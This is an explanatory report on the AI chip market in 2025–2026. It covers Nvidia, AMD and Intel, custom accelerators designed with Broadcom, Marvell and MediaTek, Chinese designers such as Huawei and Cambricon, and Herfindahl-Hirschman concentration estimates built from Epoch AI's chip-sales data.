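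AMD's supply has improved. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AMD's Lisa Su met TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October and afterwards said AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year. AMD said it had secured manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory for the increase. But demand for its data-centre products still exceeded supply in November, according to 东方财富网. Nvidia's supply advantage may be the hardest of its advantages to overcome quickly, since better software does not relieve a shortage of memory or packaging.

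### AMD's accelerators and its large customers

AMD released the MI300X, its first widely used accelerator for large AI models, in December 2023. It had 192 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on Nvidia's H100. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on one MI300X but needs two H100s. This made the MI300X attractive for running trained models, even to customers who preferred Nvidia for training. The MI355X followed in 2025. The current MI400 series includes the MI455X, which AMD sells in Helios racks for AI, and the MI430X for scientific supercomputers.

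AMD reported record data-centre revenue of $5.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026, but its accelerator sales fell from the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first-quarter results, driven by skyrocketing data center CPU demand* (2026). AMD's recent growth has therefore depended heavily on CPUs. It is counting on a few very large agreements for future accelerator sales. The companies measure these agreements in gigawatts of electrical power, and one gigawatt can power several hundred thousand accelerators.

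In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years, starting with one gigawatt of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million of its shares at one cent each. OpenAI gains the right to buy the first portion when the first gigawatt is in place, and the rest as its purchases grow towards six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion.

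The warrant works like a volume discount paid in AMD shares. The more OpenAI buys from AMD, the more shares it can get, and it also gains if its orders raise AMD's value. AMD gets a customer whose engineers will improve AMD's software and whose example may persuade others to buy. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company.

AMD made a similar agreement with Meta in 2026. According to *AMD Partners with Meta on 6GW GPU Deployment, Issues 160M-Share Warrants*, the agreement also covers up to six gigawatts of GPUs and lets Meta earn up to 160 million AMD shares, and Meta will use a custom version of AMD's chip. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares in the second quarter of 2026. If both customers earned all their shares, they would together own about a sixth of the company.

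Anthropic followed in July 2026 with a plan for up to two gigawatts of AMD GPUs, with the first gigawatt to start in the first half of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* points out that in this deal the supplier is investing in its customer, as AMD committed to put up to $5 billion into Anthropic. Wheatley reports that AMD also put $1 billion into a share offering by Meta. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic as well. For both AMD and Nvidia, orders that come with such payments are weaker evidence of customer preference than ordinary purchases would be.

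The three agreements total at most 14 gigawatts. Kovar reports that customers plan to install roughly three gigawatts of AMD's chips in 2027, so most of the capacity is years away. Even at OpenAI, AMD is one of several suppliers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's disclosed contracts, with 10 from Nvidia, 6 from AMD and 10 from custom chips that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom.

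### Why Intel failed in accelerators

Intel had sold CPUs to data centres for decades, but this gave its accelerators little advantage. The x86 programs that keep customers loyal to Intel run on the CPU, and an accelerator needs different code. Customers could also connect Nvidia's GPUs to Intel's CPUs through a standard interface, so buying Intel's CPUs gave them no reason to buy its accelerators.

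Intel also kept changing its plans. It bought the AI chip start-up Nervana in 2016, then paid about $2 billion for a competing start-up, Habana Labs, in December 2019 and soon dropped Nervana's chips. Habana's accelerator, Gaudi, became Intel's main AI product. Intel was also developing a separate line of data-centre GPUs. The first major one, Ponte Vecchio, arrived late and was used mainly in Aurora, an American government supercomputer. Intel cancelled the planned successor in 2023. It then planned to merge the two lines in a chip called Falcon Shores, but decided in January 2025 not to sell that either.

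Gaudi and the GPUs used different software, so developers could not easily move their work from one line to the other. A programmer who learnt CUDA in 2010 could still use that knowledge on Nvidia's chips in 2026, but code tuned for Nervana or Ponte Vecchio had no successor chip to run on. For that reason, even a good Gaudi chip would have been a risky purchase.

Intel expected Gaudi to bring in $500 million in 2024, less than half a percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $115.3 billion in roughly the same year. Intel missed that target, and its chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, partly blamed software that was hard to use. Intel's own factories did not help much, since TSMC made Gaudi 3 and the main computing parts of Ponte Vecchio.

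Intel now supplies Nvidia's accelerator business instead of challenging it directly. The OECD notes that Intel will make CPUs for Nvidia's AI systems. Intel still develops its own accelerators, but AMD has overtaken it in the data centre. According to *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026), AMD forecasts total revenue of $17 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, which would exceed Intel's for the first time.

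### Chips named in research papers

Sales figures don't show who uses the chips or how. Air Street Press and the research search company Zeta Alpha track mentions of particular chips in openly published AI papers. Based on counts up to 1 June, they project 49,339 mentions for 2026. Nvidia's chips account for 44,715 of these, or about 91%. AMD's account for 472, or just under 1%, up from 251 in 2025. Those of Habana, the maker of Gaudi, account for 24.

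Apple's chips have 998 mentions, more than twice as many as AMD's, probably because researchers run small models on their own Macs. Nvidia also benefits from personal hardware. Its RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has 6,557 mentions, nearly 14 times as many as all of AMD's chips. This supports the idea that CUDA's availability on cheap cards helps keep researchers with Nvidia.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure how much AI computing each firm supplies. A paper that used one gaming card counts as much as one that used 10,000 data-centre GPUs. The largest AI companies publish little of their best work, and researchers who use a model through a cloud service often do not know which chips it runs on. Mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7% in 2026 even though Google relies on them for its leading models. AMD's largest customers are also AI and cloud companies, so its share of papers probably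 understates its share of use.

The count also lags behind the market. The A100, released in 2020, is still the most frequently named Nvidia chip in 2026, with 15,327 mentions. Blackwell chips, which made up most of Nvidia's accelerator sales in 2025, have only 902. Any gains AMD makes with Helios may take years to appear in the count.

Air Street Press also counts the GPUs in known data centres, which avoids some of these problems but leaves large gaps. It found 460,904 installed GPUs of the H100's generation. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold four million of them outside China by October 2025. The count therefore equals only about one-ninth of that number.

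### A duopoly or a leader with a small rival

Nvidia and AMD are the main firms that sell advanced AI accelerators in large numbers on the open market outside China, but Nvidia is much larger. AMD has at most about 5% of the two firms' combined accelerator revenue, and it cannot yet make enough chips to take many customers from Nvidia at once. AMD is a stronger competitor in x86 processors, where it has about a third of units and Intel has to consider AMD's response whenever it sets a price.

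AMD's own forecasts would not soon close the gap with Nvidia. 东方财富网 reports that AMD expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, and data centres to provide more than 80% of that revenue. At their minimum, these figures imply data-centre revenue of about $75 billion for the year, including CPUs, which is less than Nvidia earned from data centres in a single quarter of 2026.

AMD matters more than its market share suggests, because large customers can bargain with Nvidia by threatening to buy from AMD instead. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have placed orders with AMD, which makes it a second supplier for them, although deliveries will take years. Smaller companies that depend on CUDA have much less choice. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, which gives the largest buyers an alternative to both firms and may limit Nvidia's power more than AMD does.

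## AI accelerators designed by or for their users

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all use Nvidia's accelerators, and each also has its own accelerator. A custom chip lets a large user fit the hardware to its models and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. But a handful of partner firms do part of the design work for nearly all of these companies.

### How Google gets a TPU

Google designs its AI chips around the models it wants to run, whereas Nvidia has to design for many customers' models at once. A chatbot keeps a store of intermediate results, called the KV cache, for text it has already processed, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new word. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company chose the amount of on-chip memory in the TPU 8i, its newest chip for running trained models, to suit the KV cache of its reasoning models. It also set the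 speed of the network between chips to suit how it divides up the training of models with trillions of weights.

Google's engineers decide this high-level architecture. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom then turns it into a physical design that a factory can build from, and places the orders with TSMC. TSMC makes the silicon and packages it with high-bandwidth memory. Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom.

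Epoch AI estimates that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is around 60%, so it would charge Google about $5,000 / (1 − 0.6) = $12,500, close to Epoch AI's central estimate of $12,000. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. The two chips have similar peak speeds. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Ironwood and about 5,000 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

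Google pays roughly a third of Nvidia's price for a chip of similar speed. Its real saving is smaller because it also pays for its own chip architects, software and networking. Google claims that Ironwood's total cost of ownership is about 44% lower than an Nvidia GB200 server's.

The saving exceeds the development cost only in large volumes. Suppose a chip and its software cost $2 billion to develop and each chip saves the user $20,000. The user breaks even after 100,000 chips, which is a small order for Google but more than most companies will ever need. Even large companies can misjudge this. Tesla spent years on its Dojo training chip before disbanding the team in August 2025, and it now relies on Nvidia for training.

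Google has since brought in another partner, MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. MediaTek joined the programme in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i. MediaTek works on the 8t and Broadcom on the 8i. TrendForce reports that MediaTek handles the circuits that move data on and off the chip, a narrower job than Broadcom's.

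Google is splitting up the work partly to avoid the 15 to 20% markup it pays when it buys complete chips from Broadcom, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *Will Google's New TPU Orders Flow to Intel?* (2026) reports that, according to the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, Google was also trying to buy silicon directly from TSMC to avoid MediaTek's margin.

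### Who counts as the designer

Nvidia specifies, lays out, orders and sells its own GPUs, while Google shares those jobs with partners for its TPU. Epoch AI attributes TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon because they design the chips and install them in their own data centres.

A good argument for that choice is that Google can move work from Broadcom to MediaTek and still have a TPU, but neither partner can produce a TPU without Google. Google appears to be using this freedom. 界面新闻's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026) reports Kuo's finding that Google had cut its 2027 orders for the Broadcom-designed 8i by about a million chips, or roughly 20% of that year's shipments, and planned to take more of the 8t. Kuo attributed the change to shortages of components and electricity, and to Google's policy of giving the development of its leading models priority for computing power.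 He did not present it as a judgement on Broadcom.

Broadcom would still be hard to replace. According to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it has a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs, and another to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. A government that wanted to change a TPU's features would need Google, which decides what the chip can do, but it could ask Broadcom how many TPUs exist, because Broadcom places the factory orders.

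Other companies divide the work differently.

| Chip | Company that specifies it | Design partners | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Broadcom, MediaTek | Millions of chips |
| Trainium | Amazon | Marvell, Alchip | Over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026 |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | Hundreds of thousands of chips, mostly older models |
| Maia | Microsoft | Marvell | Not published |
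| Jalapeño | OpenAI | Broadcom | First shipments in mid-2026 |

Amazon does more of the design itself. It bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip design company, in 2015. Annapurna develops Trainium with help from Marvell, an American chip company, and Alchip, a Taiwanese one. Those partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU. Epoch AI cites an estimate that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. The chip has about two-thirds the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which sold for more than $20,000.

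Microsoft has had more trouble with its own chips. Its first, Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, according to Tom's Hardware. Its second, Maia 200, was about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for design changes that made simulations of the chip unstable. Microsoft began using it in January 2026 to run OpenAI's models and its own Copilot assistant. A custom chip tied too closely to one user can therefore suffer if that user's needs change during the years of design work.

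Meta uses its MTIA chips to run trained models for Facebook and Instagram, but still trains its leading models on Nvidia's chips. It had installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips by March 2026, though Epoch AI thinks most were early versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Meta plans much faster versions and, according to TrendForce, expects to install three gigawatts of MTIA chips by the end of 2028. Its agreement with AMD covers up to six gigawatts.

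OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, also runs trained models. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping it by early August 2026 and expected OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts of it in 2027. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that Jalapeño could run leading models at half the cost of a GPU. Broadcom sells the chip, and Tan was describing its performance on OpenAI's models, which the two companies designed it to run. It may do much worse on other models.

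### Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek

Broadcom's customers compete with one another. TrendForce (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as customers, and probably Fujitsu and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Marvell works with Amazon and Microsoft, and in August 2026 it also agreed to design chips with Google for use alongside TPUs (Hart, 2026, *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*). Tom's Hardware estimates that Broadcom and Marvell together have about 95% of the market for designing custom AI chips with the companies that use them. Chip design is therefore more concentrated than the number of companies with their own accelerators suggests.

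Broadcom earns much more from custom AI chips than Marvell does. Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the three months to 2 August 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier. Custom accelerators made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion, and most of the rest came from networking chips. Marvell expected at most $11 billion from custom AI chips in all of 2026.

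Rivals share Broadcom as a partner partly because of its experience. Broadcom has worked on TPUs since 2014, so its engineers have already solved many of the problems a new customer faces, such as how to connect a large processor to its memory. Broadcom also has established access to TSMC's manufacturing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had secured about 60% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, Broadcom about 15% and AMD about 11%. A company that designed a chip alone would have to secure its own share of the remainder.

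The disadvantage is that Broadcom's customers also compete for its supply. Tan said in September that demand for 2027 exceeded the $115 billion of AI chips Broadcom planned to sell. If Broadcom cannot fill every order, it has to decide which customers wait, and its customers include most of the leading American AI developers.

MediaTek may weaken Broadcom's position. Counterpoint Research forecasts that MediaTek will ship nearly five million custom AI chips in 2028, or 26% of the total. That would put it second behind Broadcom and leave Broadcom and Marvell with at most 74% between them. Counterpoint expects the growth to come mainly from Google's TPU 8t and its successor, so the forecast depends heavily on Google. If Google succeeded in buying directly from TSMC, MediaTek could ship many chips but earn little from each.

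### How much computing power runs on custom chips

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, more than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its chips had the combined peak speed of about five million H100s, and TPUs provided the equivalent of almost four million of those. TPUs therefore made up roughly 80% of Google's capacity and about a fifth of the world's. The other large American cloud companies still got most of their capacity from Nvidia.

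Google does not publish the number of TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI has to infer it from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Custom accelerators made up around 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for some $12 billion. The last step is to divide by the price of a chip, which depends on the model:

$$\frac{\$12\text{ billion}}{\$4{,}100}\approx 2.9\text{ million}\qquad\qquad\frac{\$12\text{ billion}}{\$12{,}000}= 1\text{ million}$$

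The higher number would be right if Google had bought only the cheap sixth-generation chip, and the lower one if it had bought only Ironwood. It bought a mixture, and Epoch AI estimates the proportions from interviews and industry reports. The error in computing power is smaller than the error in the number of chips, because the more expensive chips are also faster. Epoch AI estimates that the TPUs' combined computing power equals that of 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100s.

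Amazon's disclosures provide a check on such indirect estimates. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's method for Google uses better financial data, but this discrepancy is a reason to treat the TPU figures as approximate. Even at the low end of the range, Google would have several times as much computing power from custom chips as Amazon, whose 1.4 million chips had the combined speed of about 930,000 H100s.

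Forecasters expected custom chips to gain market share in 2026. In May, Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that servers with custom chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments for the year. In the same forecast, shipments of custom chips grew by 44.6% and those of merchant GPUs by 16.1%. If those two groups are the whole market, the forecast implies that custom chips had a share of about 24% in 2025.

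The full-year result is not yet known, but sales of both kinds of chip have grown much faster than those rates. Broadcom's shipments of custom accelerators more than tripled in the year to its August quarter, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October. This suggests that custom chips are gaining share, although Broadcom is only one supplier and revenue can rise through higher prices as well as more servers.

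### Custom chips for outside customers

Google and Amazon first offered their chips to others by renting them out through their clouds. Anthropic became the most important customer of both. By October 2025 Amazon was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at a site in Indiana, and Google had agreed to provide Anthropic with up to a million TPUs. Amazon later agreed to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. A developer that rents these chips gets an alternative to Nvidia without paying to design one, but the cloud company owns and operates the machines.

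In 2026 TPUs also began to reach customers by another route. Broadcom announced in April that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027 if Anthropic's business continued to do well. CRN reports that by September Broadcom planned to deliver one gigawatt of Ironwood chips to Anthropic in 2026 and five gigawatts of the TPU 8i in 2027, with perhaps another ten in 2028. Tan expected Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027. Hart reports that Google earned its first revenue from direct sales of TPU hardware in the second quarter of 2026.

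The TPU is therefore now part custom chip and part merchant chip. Google's engineers still design it around Google's models, but another company will soon take more of Broadcom's output than Google does. Only a few very large customers can get TPUs outside Google's cloud, but for them the TPU competes directly with Nvidia's and AMD's products.

These deals also make it harder to tell who controls the chips. Epoch AI counts all TPUs up to the end of 2025 as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, but plans to revisit this as Broadcom supplies other companies. Tan expects Anthropic and OpenAI to run their own data centres eventually. Google would then have designed the chips in a data centre it neither owned nor operated.

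Anthropic now depends on Broadcom as both a supplier and a lender. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had committed to lease TPUs for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. Broadcom agreed to lend up to $42 billion, about a third of the total, through notes that could convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's double role created potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. If Anthropic missed certain payments, much of what it owed under the lease could fall due at once.

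Google's interests are mixed too, because selling TPUs to Anthropic brings in revenue and spreads the cost of designing each TPU over more chips, but also strengthens a company whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Kuo's account suggests that Google puts its own model developers first when supply is short. It is unclear whether the reported cut in TPU 8i orders affects the chips that Broadcom plans to deliver to Anthropic.

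### Huawei and other Chinese designers

Chinese accelerator designers have a separate market and supply chain. Huawei, the largest, sells its Ascend chips almost entirely within China. Cambricon, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designs chips that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes. Alibaba and Baidu also have chip businesses that began by serving their own clouds, much like Google's.

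During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of that year, equivalent to slightly more than a million H100s. Its estimates of Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 710,000 H100s, which would be roughly 60 to 70% of the Chinese total. Huawei's share of new sales in late 2025 was probably higher, since official exports of Nvidia's chips had paused. These figures leave out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Huawei's share of what they use is lower.

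Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Epoch AI's best estimate for 2025 is about 800,000 Ascend chips, including 600,000 of the newer 910C. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, leaving out those that used silicon from TSMC or imported high-bandwidth memory. If so, much of Huawei's output in 2025 relied on foreign parts that it can no longer easily buy.

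The outlook for 2026 depends on how many chips SMIC can make in their place. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aimed to produce 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, but that its yield, the share of chips that work, was only around 20%. At that yield, a factory needs four times as much silicon per working chip as it would at 80%. The target is double the 300,000 that Bloomberg estimated Huawei made in 2025, but the same as Epoch AI's figure of 600,000.

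Cambricon is growing faster from a much smaller base. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's annual reports that the company sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, up from 25,000 in 2024. Each has about a quarter of an H100's peak speed, so the 2025 sales were equivalent to fewer than 30,000 H100s, about 5% of Huawei's total for the year. The chip's average price rose by 26% to around $8,500, which is consistent with Chinese buyers having fewer alternatives after the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20. Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, but it relies on SMIC to make them, as Huawei now does.

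### Why AMD is not clearly second

AMD is second to Nvidia on the open market, but Google has a stronger claim to second place when custom chips are included. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion on TPUs in 2024, when AMD's accelerator revenue was about $5 billion. The gap widened in 2025, when Google spent around $12 billion and AMD took in between $3.8 billion and $5.4 billion in the first three quarters. Google pays less for each chip than AMD's customers do, so its lead in computing power is larger than its lead in spending.

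Broadcom would rank second if the firm that lays out and sells a chip counted as its designer. Its custom accelerator revenue in the August quarter was at least 2.8 times AMD's third-quarter accelerator revenue. Amazon is harder to rank because it has many Trainium chips, but they are slower than AMD's, and AMD does not publish how many it sells.

AMD's new agreements may not change this ranking soon. Broadcom expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take more than six gigawatts of its custom accelerators in 2027, about twice what AMD's customers plan to install that year.

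## How concentrated each market is

AMD's rank among accelerator designers and the concentration of the accelerator market both depend on whether Google's chips count. Measured by computing power, accelerators are somewhat less concentrated than x86 processors if custom chips count, and far more concentrated if only Nvidia's and AMD's chips do. Measured by money, accelerators are more concentrated than x86 processors in both cases.

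### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Economists and competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI}=s_1^2+s_2^2+\dots+s_n^2$$

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms more weight. For example, the score is 3,600 + 400 = 4,000 when one firm has 60% of a market and four others have 10% each, but 2,000 when five firms have equal shares.

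Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 4,000 corresponds to two and a half firms. US authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, or about 5.6 equal firms. In 2023 they lowered the threshold from 2,500, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration across the AI supply chain. Cloud computing, at 1,410, is below the current threshold.

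### The index for x86 processors

With Mercury's unit shares for the second quarter of 2026, 65.9% for Intel and 34.1% for AMD, the index is

$$65.9^2+34.1^2\approx 4{,}343+1{,}163=5{,}506,$$

which is three times the US threshold and equivalent to 1.8 equal firms. The third-quarter shares give almost the same result, 5,518.

The lowest possible score for a market with two firms is 5,000, when they split it evenly. The x86 market is already close to that minimum, and server processors are even closer if shares are measured by revenue instead of units. AMD's 46.2% share of server processor revenue in the first quarter gives a score of 5,029.

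The index falls much further if Arm processors are included. TrendForce estimates Intel's share of servers in 2026 at roughly 53%, AMD's at 27% and Arm designers' at 20%. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia each had a quarter of the Arm share, the index would be about 3,640. That is equivalent to 2.7 firms of equal size, although companies buying processors for their own servers cannot order Amazon's or Google's.

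### The index for AI accelerators

Some accelerators are many times faster than others, so simply counting chips is misleading. Epoch AI instead converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's Ironwood performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million Ironwoods count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

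The table uses totals for the fourth quarter of 2025 from Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, expressed in Epoch AI's unit.

| Designer | H100-equivalents | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6 | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100 | 4,823 |

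An index of about 4,820 is what a market of 2.1 equally sized firms would have. Counting only Nvidia and AMD raises Nvidia's share to 92.9% and the index to about 8,680, equivalent to 1.15 equally sized firms. Adding Huawei, which also sells its chips to other companies but almost entirely in China, lowers the index to about 8,020.

Nvidia's share of all accelerators was almost the same as Intel's share of x86 processors, so nearly all of the difference between the accelerator index (4,820) and the x86 index (5,506) comes from the other firms. AMD has the rest of the x86 market, which adds 1,163 to the index. Four firms divide the rest of the accelerator market and add only 525. The x86 market scores as more concentrated because Intel's rival is large. But most buyers would probably rather have one strong competitor to Intel than several small competitors to Nvidia, two of which design chips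 mainly for their own data centres.

The table also leaves out smaller designers, such as Microsoft and Meta. If many such firms together supplied another 5% of the total, the index would fall to about 4,350.

### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue, divides it among chip models using what executives tell investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from its new Blackwell chips in the three months to January 2025, for example. At Epoch AI's average price of $37,000:

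$$\frac{\$11\text{ billion}}{\$37{,}000}\approx 297{,}000\text{ chips}$$

Each chip has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they equal roughly 750,000 H100s. Nvidia's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that sales were steady within each financial quarter. Two of this quarter's three months fell in 2024, so this assumption puts about 198,000 of the chips in that year. Epoch AI's full model gives 201,000 for the fourth quarter of 2024.

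Prices are a major source of error in estimating chip numbers from revenue, because buyers negotiate them privately. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 or H200 cost between $22,000 and $30,000 in 2025. For the same revenue, the lower price would imply over a third more chips than the higher one. Epoch AI also has to allow for the share of Nvidia's computing revenue that comes from software, cloud services and other server parts.

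Nvidia has published totals that can be used to check the method. Its chief executive said that by October 2025 it had shipped four million GPUs of the H100's generation and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If every Blackwell GPU had the speed that Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's totals would amount to about 8% more computing power than the model's, which is a small error for a method that takes its prices from press reports.

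The other estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database are weaker. The Google estimate is based on Broadcom's accounts. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' figures and warns readers not to take its error ranges too literally. It describes the Amazon figures as the least certain.

Where Epoch AI calculates error ranges, most run from about two-thirds of the estimate to one and a half times the estimate, with a 90% chance of containing the true number. An error of that size in Google's estimate alone could put the accelerator index anywhere from about 4,400 to 5,300. Accelerators would still score below x86 processors, but possibly by only 200 points, which is too small a gap to rank the two markets firmly.

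An independent estimate of the whole market is fairly close to Epoch AI's. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) valued third-quarter 2025 sales of AI processors and accelerators at $58 billion, while Epoch AI's estimates for the five designers add up to about $50 billion. The TechInsights figure also includes some CPUs and covers more firms.

Even when the sales figures are right, H100-equivalents are also limited because they compare chips by the peak speed on their specification sheets. Real programs run slower than that, by different amounts on different chips. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's H20, a reduced chip made for China, at 15% of an H100. But the H20 reads its memory slightly faster than an H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a model generates text for users, so an H20 is far more useful for that work than the 15% rating implies.

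Epoch AI has begun to measure capacity for running AI agents separately. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines Epoch AI's chip sales data with an index of how fast chips run agents. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A designer whose newest chips suit agents may therefore have a larger share of agent capacity than of H100-equivalents.

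### Why published figures for Nvidia's share differ

News reports often put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90%, as Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) did in August. Akimitsu uses 86%. Voronoi's figure for the end of 2025 is 65.5%, and Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of the computing power of the AI chips in Epoch AI's data. These figures can all be roughly right because they measure different things.

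Epoch AI's data for the third quarter of 2025 show how much the choice of measure matters. Epoch AI published its table for that quarter before Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 total, so the calculation below uses about 325,000 Trainium2 chips, half of Epoch AI's later estimate for the second half of 2025.

| Third quarter of 2025 | Chips | Computing power | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of the five designers' total | 42% | 64% | 79% |
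| Nvidia's share of the Nvidia and AMD total | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| HHI, five designers | 3,050 | 4,600 | 6,330 |
| HHI, Nvidia and AMD only | 8,200 | 8,550 | 9,060 |

Nvidia sold well under half of the chips, but its share of computing power was higher because its chips were faster than most others. Its average chip that quarter equalled 2.3 H100s, while Google's average TPU equalled about one.

Nvidia's share of spending was even higher because its chips cost more for the same speed. Its customers paid about $16,600 per H100-equivalent, while Google paid Broadcom about $4,500. This comparison favours custom chips because Google's price excludes its own design work and any profit for itself. Spending figures are a good guide to who earns money from AI chips, but they understate how much of the world's AI runs on custom chips.

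Leaving out custom chips has a larger effect than changing the unit. Nvidia has at least 90% of the two-firm total on all three measures. Huxiu's figure fits a count that leaves out most custom chips. The 86% in Akimitsu's study is closer to a revenue share that includes them. That share alone would put the index between 7,396 and 7,592, depending on how the other firms divide the remaining 14%.

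Some published market shares cover new sales, and others cover all the chips sold so far. A designer that gained a large share of new AI chip sales would soon have a similar share of the total, because the total is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of the year was less than a year old.

Complete figures by designer don't exist yet for late 2026, but the partial data suggest little change in concentration. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $86 billion to $91 billion in its latest quarter. In the quarters closest to Nvidia's, Broadcom's revenue from custom accelerators was $12.2 billion and AMD's revenue from accelerators was at most $4.3 billion. If Broadcom is counted as a single designer in place of its customers, Nvidia has about 84% of the total and the concentration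 index is 7,200 to 7,300. Including Amazon and Huawei would lower both numbers somewhat.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, two and a half times Google's total a year earlier. It also reports that the computing power sold each quarter, across all designers, has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. If that trend held, Google's share of the computing power sold was still about 21%. This estimate leaves out any TPUs that came through MediaTek, so the true share may be higher.

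Forecasters expect custom chips to outnumber merchant GPUs. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* predicts that more than 15 million custom chips will ship in 2028, exceeding shipments of data-centre GPUs. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports an analyst's view that Google's chips alone could outnumber Nvidia's that year.

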